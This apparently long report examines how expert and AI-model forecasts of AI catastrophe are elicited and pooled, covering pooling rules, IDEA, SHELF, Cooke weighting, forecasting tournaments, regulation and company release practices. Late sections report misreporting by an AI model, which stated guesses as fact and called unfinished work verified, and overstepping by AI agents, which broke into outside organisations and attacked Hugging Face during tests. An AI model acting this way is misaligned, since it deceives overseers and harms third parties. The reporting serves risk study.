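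### Three rules for five estimates

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so 40% becomes 2/3 and 1% becomes 1/99. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the facilitator multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.0604. Converting this to a probability gives 0.0604/1.0604, or 5.7%. A change in one member's answer affects the results of the three rules differently.

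| Rule | Original answers | If 40% becomes 90% | If 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

The mean is the right rule if each member has a different theory of how the agents behave, exactly one theory is correct, and the facilitator has no idea which. Its squared error also never exceeds the members' average squared error, which follows from Page's identity. Its weakness is that the highest answer dominates when the event is rare. Here, the 40% answer contributes eight of the mean's 11.6 percentage points.

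The median protects the company against one careless or self-interested answer. If a member who wanted to stop the release said 99%, the median would still be 5%. But a well-founded estimate of 40% also has no more effect on the median than an estimate of 6% would.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the ratio between probabilities, so the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it amounts to averaging the experts' log-odds. In its example, two experts give three possible outcomes odds of 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric mean is 15:3:2, which gives the second outcome a probability of 15%, whereas a plain average of the experts' probabilities gives it 20.5%. The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to the second expert's estimate of 5%, and that expert presumably had a reason for going so low.

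This rule also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a bank's report doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean of the odds doubles too, and the probability rises to 10.8%. With the plain mean, the facilitator gets 18.2% by updating each member's answer before averaging and 20.8% by averaging first. But a single overconfident answer near zero can drag the geometric mean down. If one answer is exactly zero, the combined probability is zero whatever the others think. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) explicitly adopts this convention unless another forecaster has said 100%.

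The choice of rule seems to matter little on everyday questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) combined forecasts from three language models and measured the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. The median and a trimmed mean (which drops the extremes) scored 0.197, and two versions of the geometric mean scored 0.194. That difference is much smaller than the margins of error, which were about 0.024. The rules differ most for catastrophes, where nobody has the outcomes needed to compare them. The invented company should therefore choose its rule before it sees the experts' answers, and show the board all five answers beside the combined figure.

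### When the unusual answer is the informed one

The 40% came from the machine-learning researcher. The day before, she had watched the agent split a held payment in eight of 20 tests, and nobody else on the panel had heard about the tests. No average of the five answers makes good use of this evidence, because the other four members wrongly believed the product was better behaved. The facilitator should circulate the test results and ask everyone again.

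The researcher's estimate could still be too high. She knows how often the agent splits payments, but the systems administrator may know that banks can usually reverse a fraudulent payment within a day. The facilitator can test her estimate by asking which facts it depends on, checking those facts, and asking the other experts what they would have estimated had they known them. If the researcher had no new facts and simply found the scenario vivid, there would be a good case for using the median of the experts' estimates.

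The best combined estimate is sometimes higher than any member's. Suppose two members would both have started at 10%, or odds of 1/9. One learns something that raises her estimate to 20%, which multiplies her odds by 2.25. The other learns something different that raises his to 40%, which multiplies his odds by 6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both should have odds of 1/9 × 2.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean all fall between 20% and 40%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that any average of this kind wastes information when forecasters disagree.

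A mixed panel is especially likely to be in that position, because its members hold different evidence. But multiplying is right only if the evidence is separate. If both members had read the same bank's report, an estimate of 60% would count that report twice. A facilitator who cannot tell from the written reasons whether the evidence is separate should let the members talk.

### IDEA and SHELF

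Two well-known procedures put a discussion between private estimates and the final figure. Australian researchers developed the first, the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Members read the question and the background material. Each then privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The group talks about what the question means, what evidence each person used and why the answers differ, but does not try to agree.
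3. **Estimate.** Each member privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers, usually with a plain mean.

Asking for the extremes first makes members think of reasons for both high and low values before they settle on a best estimate. When the answer is a quantity, such as the largest loss at any client, members also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The facilitator can adjust the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%, before combining them.

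The second procedure is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. The facilitator first assembles a dossier of the evidence and trains the members in stating probabilities. Each member then privately gives a plausible range for the quantity, along with a median and quartiles. These three values divide the range into four parts that the member thinks are equally likely to contain the quantity. The facilitator fits a curve to each member's answers and shows the group all the curves side by side. The group discusses them and agrees on a single curve representing what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

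The imaginary observer helps because the economist can accept a curve as a fair summary without giving up her own view. However, SHELF requires the group to agree on a final curve, so a confident manager can pull it towards his own. IDEA avoids this by keeping the second answers private, but no member checks whether the facilitator's average is plausible, as a SHELF group would have done in discussion. IDEA looks safer for the invented company, where rank and a release date put pressure on people.

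### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

IDEA's usual mean counts everyone equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed giving more weight to people who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. His method, the classical model, has five steps:

1. The facilitator writes test questions, known as seed questions, whose answers the members do not know but the facilitator does or soon will. "How many trial clients installed the last update within a week?" would be one.
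2. For each test question and each real one, members give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a value it is equally likely to be above or below, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The facilitator scores calibration. For a well-calibrated member, the truth falls outside the outer two values about 10% of the time.
4. The facilitator scores informativeness. As Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explain, an expert who gives narrow intervals is more informative than one who gives wide ones.
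5. The facilitator multiplies the two scores, gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, and averages the members' answers to the real questions with those weights.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance, and it falls steeply. With 20 test questions, a member whose ranges miss the truth twice, once on each side, can score 1. A member who misses six times, three on each side, scores about 0.10. With 12 misses, the score is about one in 700,000. If only the first two members took part and they were equally informative, the first would get 91% of the weight and the second 9%.

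There is some evidence that the scores track expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and informativeness. It also reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. That result overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers judged the forecasts by the model's own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights.

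A fairer test uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), and performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that the cutoff is part of the problem. In its simulations of eight-expert panels with 20 test questions, choosing the cutoff that made the combined forecast look best on those questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. The resulting forecasts did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without a cutoff, performance weights reduced the forecasting error by 13% to 19%. The simulations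 assumed that experts' skill stays the same from one set of questions to the next, which may not be true of real experts.

A company that uses performance weights should therefore include every member's probability. Williams and colleagues also relay a warning that the weights are uncertain, a problem equal weighting avoids. With six members and a few test questions, equal weights are the sensible default.

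### What to ask about events that have never happened

Test questions work best when they resemble the real ones. An expert on dams can answer questions about past floods, but there is no list of past AI catastrophes. Even with a suitable series of events, a facilitator would need several thousand comparable cases to tell whether a forecaster who says one in 1,000 is more accurate than one who says one in 10,000.

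Weighting experts by their scores on test questions is harder when the panel covers several fields. If all the test questions are about software, the political scientist will score badly and lose weight on whether a government would retaliate, the question she understands best. The facilitator could write separate questions for each field, but ten questions for each of six fields makes 60. Members would have less work if they answered only the questions in their own field, but then the economist might outscore the engineer just because the economist's questions were easier.

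The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the best evidence on whether ordinary questions can identify people who are good at judging catastrophic risks. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded some long-range answers according to how well participants predicted other people's forecasts.

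By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on them. Forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with how likely they thought the long-term dangers were. Weighting each forecaster by their accuracy on the 38 questions would have barely changed the panel's estimate of the probability of extinction.

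The same results support combining forecasts. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The specialists did better on AI itself. On average, they had given a probability of 24.6% to what happened on four measures of AI progress, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Four related surprises in a single technology are a small sample, but they are a reason not to let generalists overrule specialists automatically.

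### Disagreements that survive discussion

The tournament's two groups disagreed most about AI. In the results Hadshar wrote up with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

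Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, tried to find out why by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

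The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. But when asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. A good part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and how complete the damage could be.

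Averaging the two groups' estimates would hide this. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither camp would have had a reason to hold either figure. It would be more useful to give the board both estimates and the assumption that divides them, which here is the speed of change.

Narrower questions tend to produce more usable answers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Many participants had expected that ability to be years away, but tests soon indicated that a model already had it. Because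 the researchers had asked for both estimates, readers could use the 1.5% figure without a new survey. Participants also estimated the risk with specific safeguards in place, which can help policymakers decide which ones to adopt.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, breaks the question down further. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), it built nine models of cyberattacks. Experts in a Delphi study estimated how AI with a given test score would change factors such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combined these estimates, including their uncertainty, into an estimate of harm. A security engineer can estimate the chance of success and an economist the damage, so nobody has to guess the total. But errors multiply too, so if experts put each of three factors at twice its true value, the result is eight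 times too high. The models also leave out any kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Does profession predict the estimate?

The institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is large enough for comparisons between professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also includes answers from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. When the institute launched the panel, it said it had seen no systematic differences between the beliefs of the four groups of experts.

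This finding concerned forecasts of AI progress and its effects. The professions may still differ about catastrophes, and the institute has not published a breakdown by profession for those. But the finding suggests that adding an economist will not necessarily change a panel's average, even if she names risks that no engineer would. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between individual experts made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts. A facilitator who wants a range of estimates should therefore ask candidates about their views as well as their professions.

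### Why one panel gives 0.3% and another 21.5%

When the institute launched its forecasting dashboard in September 2026, it cited an estimate by LEAP's experts of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance over almost the same period, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That 21.5% is about 70 times the LEAP figure, but the two groups were estimating very different events.

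| Who estimated | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP's experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| LEAP's experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| The tournament's experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
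| The tournament's superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is over 800 times higher, and financial damage alone cannot meet it.

The Delphi study's money threshold matters more than it seems to because, as one of the study's experts argued, fraud alone might pass it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the median expert in that survey expects $25 billion for 2026 and $46 billion for 2031. Not all of these losses involve AI, but the totals make the Delphi expert's argument plausible.

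LEAP's question about smaller harms allows a closer comparison because it also uses a $100 billion threshold. Its experts gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2031. If the 25% assumes that the event will happen at some point, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%, which is still close to the 21.5%. Some of the gap probably remains, because 50 deaths are enough for LEAP's question, which covers every way AI might cause the harm, whereas the Delphi experts gave many individual risks more than 10% each.

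Part of the remaining difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 0.3% and a tenth says 20%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 2.3%.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Someone who had no idea how likely each outcome was, and so split the Delphi study's 100 points evenly across its five levels of harm, would give a catastrophe a 20% chance. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people lean towards an even split across whatever categories they are given. Wording can also have an enormous effect on people who have no settled view. In the institute's surveys, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers phrased the question differently. Wording presumably affects specialists less, but it may still affect them.

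Forecasts that depend on scenarios also need a check that the scenarios cover the range of progress experts expect. LEAP's median expert raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 to 1% if AI progresses rapidly by then, and lowers it to 0.08% if progress is slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that even the slowest scenario in an earlier wave described something close to artificial general intelligence, so someone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose. In the recent wave, the institute describes the slow scenario as one in which AI is merely a capable assistant.

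Samples differ too. The Delphi study's volunteers may have been unusually worried, and so may the tournament's experts. Of those experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could mean that worried people become experts or that expertise makes people worried.

The published figures therefore do not show that two communities of experts disagree seventyfold. The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from studies in which both groups answered the same question, such as the tournament, where their answers were 0.35% and 0.01%.

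### Objections to giving a single probability

Some critics think these probabilities do more harm than good. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in October 2026, argues that no validated method produces estimates of extinction risk from AI, so they are guesses that look like measurements. It also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's number does not provide one. Its writers do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises LEAP.

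CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* says that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and illustrates the difference with a die. One side has a star, three sides might, and two do not. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure would hide how little anyone knows. CSET recommends methods that report both ends of the range.

The invented company could give a lower and an upper probability of a large loss from split payments. The lower figure would count only the routes to such a loss seen in tests, and the upper figure would add those that nobody can rule out. If a new safeguard lowered both, the board would have a reason to adopt it even without knowing the true probability. But two figures are harder to compare with a 10% limit than one, so the board may be tempted to quote whichever suits it.

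### Language models on the panel

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by language models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of capabilities, keeps at most one from each family, and publishes the unweighted median of their answers. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

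AIRO put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. LEAP's experts gave 2% by 2050. The models' own estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A few weeks later, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave the dashboard's figure as under 5%. He sees an advantage in its forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can check them and they may be informative about the larger ones.

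Models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, and some now forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, though the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

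A model can match people's accuracy without adding information they lack. On some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market or a similar platform, and they can get a respectable score by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters' median had not reliably beaten it either.

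AIRO also asks the kinds of questions on which there is least evidence of forecasting skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the institute, reports doubts about models' forecasts on questions that are conditional, look decades ahead or concern AI itself. Both people and models have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Four models are worth fewer than four opinions if they make the same mistakes. When n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of

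n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.8, four models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 100 models about 1.25. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of catastrophe, but there are reasons to expect a high value. AIRO's four models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and models from different companies learn from much the same text, including published estimates by the experts they might replace. On multiple-choice questions, Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one large set of tests.

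Combining models can still help. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Averaging reduces the random error that varies from run to run, but not the error that the models share.

One model can be told to answer as an economist and then as a security engineer, and SaferAI used simulated experts like these alongside human ones. The little evidence on whether they reason differently is discouraging. People at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to adopt the views of those who expect rapid progress gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without working out what those views imply. Six such answers would look like a mixed panel but draw on only one model's knowledge.

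Test questions may be more useful for models than for people, because a model can easily answer hundreds of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to a group of language models. Equal weighting did well when all the models were strong. Cooke-style weights helped when the researchers added unreliable models, which the test questions identified. Finding test questions for catastrophes remains a problem.

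After the members give their first private answers, the invented company's facilitator could put the question to an AI model and ask for facts or past cases the members have overlooked. The relevant member could then check any it finds. The facilitator can report the model's probability on a separate line and leave it out of the average. The model's estimate will be for the wrong product unless someone states in the prompt that the approval step is off.

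## What rules require and what AI companies do with the results

The invented company chose to consult an economist and a political scientist, but the main laws and standards on AI risk don't require either. They call for risk assessments, and some recommend a mix of expertise, but their binding parts mostly concern technical evaluation, outside testers and disclosure.

### Duties and advice

Europe has the most detailed rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, known as models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Act doesn't list the professions they should consult. Independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) goes into more detail. Meta refused to sign, so it has to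 show compliance in another way.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must identify, analyse and evaluate a model's risks before it releases a new model in the EU or significantly updates an existing one. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats these steps until every risk it has identified is acceptable, so the process does not cover risks that nobody identified.

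Three parts of the chapter affect who takes part:

- The teams that evaluate a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. A team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore needs members who know biology.
- Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.
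- Companies must gather information about each risk from beyond the model itself. Expert panels, forecasts and interviews with affected people are among the suggested methods, but so are web searches and literature reviews, and a company can choose between them.

The chapter covers providers of models, not companies that only build products on them, so the invented company would not have to follow it if it built its agent on another firm's model. That model's provider would have to consider how other companies might foreseeably use the model, but it would probably not know that this company had switched off the approval step.

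The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods. It is unclear whether that includes asking people from several professions what could go wrong.

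California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The clearest call for mixed expertise is in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. One of the framework's four functions, Map, covers working out how people will use a system and what risks follow. Item MAP 1.2, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls for people from several disciplines with "broad domain and user experience expertise", and for a record of their participation. EPIC's *Framing the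 Risk Management Framework* lists practical steps that NIST suggests, including setting up interdisciplinary teams and checking that their members have a wide range of expertise and experience.

NIST's *Appendix A* describes domain experts as practitioners or scholars who know the industry or economic sector where people use the system. The hospital pharmacist fits that description. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors or employees who did not build the system. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That threatens the framework's wording on demographic diversity more than its advice to consult several disciplines.

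The law also doesn't require companies to follow the IEC's advice to use several techniques and to consult a variety of stakeholders about new and complex problems.

| Text | Force | Whose knowledge it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter | The Act is law, with fines since August 2026. The Code is one way to comply. | Evaluators who know the technology and the risk, and independent outsiders |
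| California's SB 53 | Law, with penalties | Nobody's in particular, but companies must disclose what part outsiders played |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Several disciplines, domain experts and users |
| IEC 31010 | Voluntary | A variety of stakeholders |

The record of participation that NIST requests takes almost no effort to keep and may be the most useful item in the table. A reader of the invented company's record could quickly see that nobody from a hospital took part.

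### Forecasters and specialists before GPT-4

AI companies consulted outsiders before any of these rules applied to them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tested the model before its release in March 2023. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The centre's testing team later became METR, a separate nonprofit.

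OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had higher degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them.

The company also recruited forecasters to study a structural risk, namely that launching GPT-4 would speed up the race between AI developers and lower safety standards. It asked them how the timing, publicity and sales method of the launch might affect that race. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by another six months, or publicising it more quietly, would slow the race. A separate analysis concluded that the model's main international effect would probably be higher demand for competitors' products in other countries.

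OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern, and released the model without the further delay. The forecasters had answered a question about managers' choices that testing the software could not. Nobody can check whether they were right about the delay, because OpenAI did not try it. OpenAI described its approach to such forecasts as experimental.

### Who advises on releases now

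Today's companies have more permanent arrangements. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several of the company's departments reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. The group can consult outside specialists but doesn't have to. It makes recommendations to senior managers, whose decisions the board can reverse. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules.

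A group like this brings together people in different jobs, which helps with problems such as a safeguard that one department has quietly switched off. It is less likely to include anyone who knows how hospitals buy medicines. It also works from other employees' reports on risk categories chosen in advance, so it mostly evaluates risks rather than identifying them.

Anthropic relies more on individual judgement. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Officer had judged whether the model came close to replacing the company's researchers, based on his dealings with employees and his observations of their work. Anthropic admitted that it was difficult to explain the basis for such a judgement to outsiders. It had tried to gather employees' views more systematically with surveys.

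### Asking employees whether a model could replace them

The surveys are about whether a model could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which AI develops better AI faster than people can manage the consequences. It used to rule out this capability because its models failed automated tests for it. By early 2026 the models passed nearly all of those tests, so Anthropic asked its staff. It had already surveyed employees about their use of Claude Opus 4.5.

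For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees answered. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported that five employees had first given an answer other than "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

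In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model based on a staff survey after its tests had stopped being informative. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose, and that other companies' procedures were worse.

The most detailed criticism is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions and an account of the follow-up conversations. METR found several problems:

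- **Coarse answers:** the lowest probability that anyone could choose was "below 50%". Someone who meant 1% and someone who meant 49% ticked the same box.
- **Leading wording:** the question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- **One-sided follow-up:** Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk.
- **A small sample:** even 16 identical answers would have been weak evidence. If one in six of the research staff disagreed, 16 people chosen at random would include none of them about 5% of the time.
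- **Doubtful self-knowledge:** in an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had in fact made them 19% slower.

The one-sided follow-up could have skewed the count even if nobody put pressure on the employees, and METR had no reason to think anyone did. Suppose four of the 16 think the model is likely to qualify. Two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely", while two of the other 12 misread it the other way and tick "likely". The first count is four, which is correct because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then talks only to the people who ticked "likely", it corrects two mistakes and leaves the other two, and the count falls to two. Asking everyone to explain their answer, as in a Delphi study, would have avoided this.

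METR also thought the question was too narrow, because progress could accelerate dangerously even if no model fully replaced a researcher. For example, AI systems might run all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this likely but did not examine it closely, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The survey couldn't settle this either, because its main question was about researchers at an AI company.

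Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. If these were five different people, they made up 28% of the sample, close to the 31% who initially gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up with respondents, and said it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

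Publishing the first answers was an improvement, but Anthropic's suspicion gives readers a reason to discount them without new evidence. The company wrote that the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a researcher. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this was the wrong test because the results did not rule out that the model could. Five of the 18 people surveyed saw a serious possibility that it could, which is compatible with either conclusion.

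Anthropic based the decision mostly on its own daily use of the model rather than on the survey. It again relied mostly on daily use in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, where the discussion of automated research reports no staff survey. It also used measures of how much AI was speeding up its work, but published only some of them, for competitive reasons.

Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 by its staff. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. These records don't depend on how well employees judge their own productivity. But Anthropic was looking for shortcomings, so the examples show that the model makes mistakes a good researcher would avoid, without showing how much research it can do despite them.

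### Specialists who disagree with the company's conclusion

Anthropic uses specialists more fully in its tests of biological risk. For Mythos 5, it wanted to know whether the model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new biological weapons. Outside specialists questioned the model, and pairs of biologists used it for two days on a harmless problem in plant disease. Pairs of general biologists did better overall than pairs of plant disease experts. Expert graders estimated that a pair's output represented 40 to 95 working days.

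Anthropic acknowledged that this was evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the company's threshold. Some of the specialists also told the company that the model had done work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. But reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered new, and the model tended to go along with weak plans instead of challenging them. Anthropic decided that the model was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and rated the risk as low, though higher than for any earlier model.

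Readers may disagree with that decision, but they can see the main evidence on both sides. They can also see its biggest weakness, which is that Anthropic could not check before the launch whether the model's biological designs would work, and the specialists could judge only whether they looked plausible.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents reached outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from its models acting against people's intentions as very low. Six days later, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The company raised its rating to low in its August 2026 Risk Report. It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September,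 and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Some of the evidence behind the higher rating therefore came from events that began about three months before the July assessment, which shows that a rating can already be out of date when a company publishes it. The dates do not show who knew about the events, or whether the problem was between two teams, with a contractor or with records that nobody had read.

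An incident at OpenAI the same month raises a similar question. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

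These cases suggest that a panel should also include whoever sets up the tests, who may work for a contractor. The invented company's machine-learning researcher might believe that her practice websites are cut off from the internet, while the contractor who built them knows that a recent change reconnected one. The panel should also include someone who receives complaints from outside the company, because a person whose website has crashed will not know which department to call.

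These incidents happened during testing, so an assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent them. Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks before training as well as before release. In the survey of 51 experts that they cite, 94% agreed that AGI companies should do so.

### What outside evaluators are allowed to do

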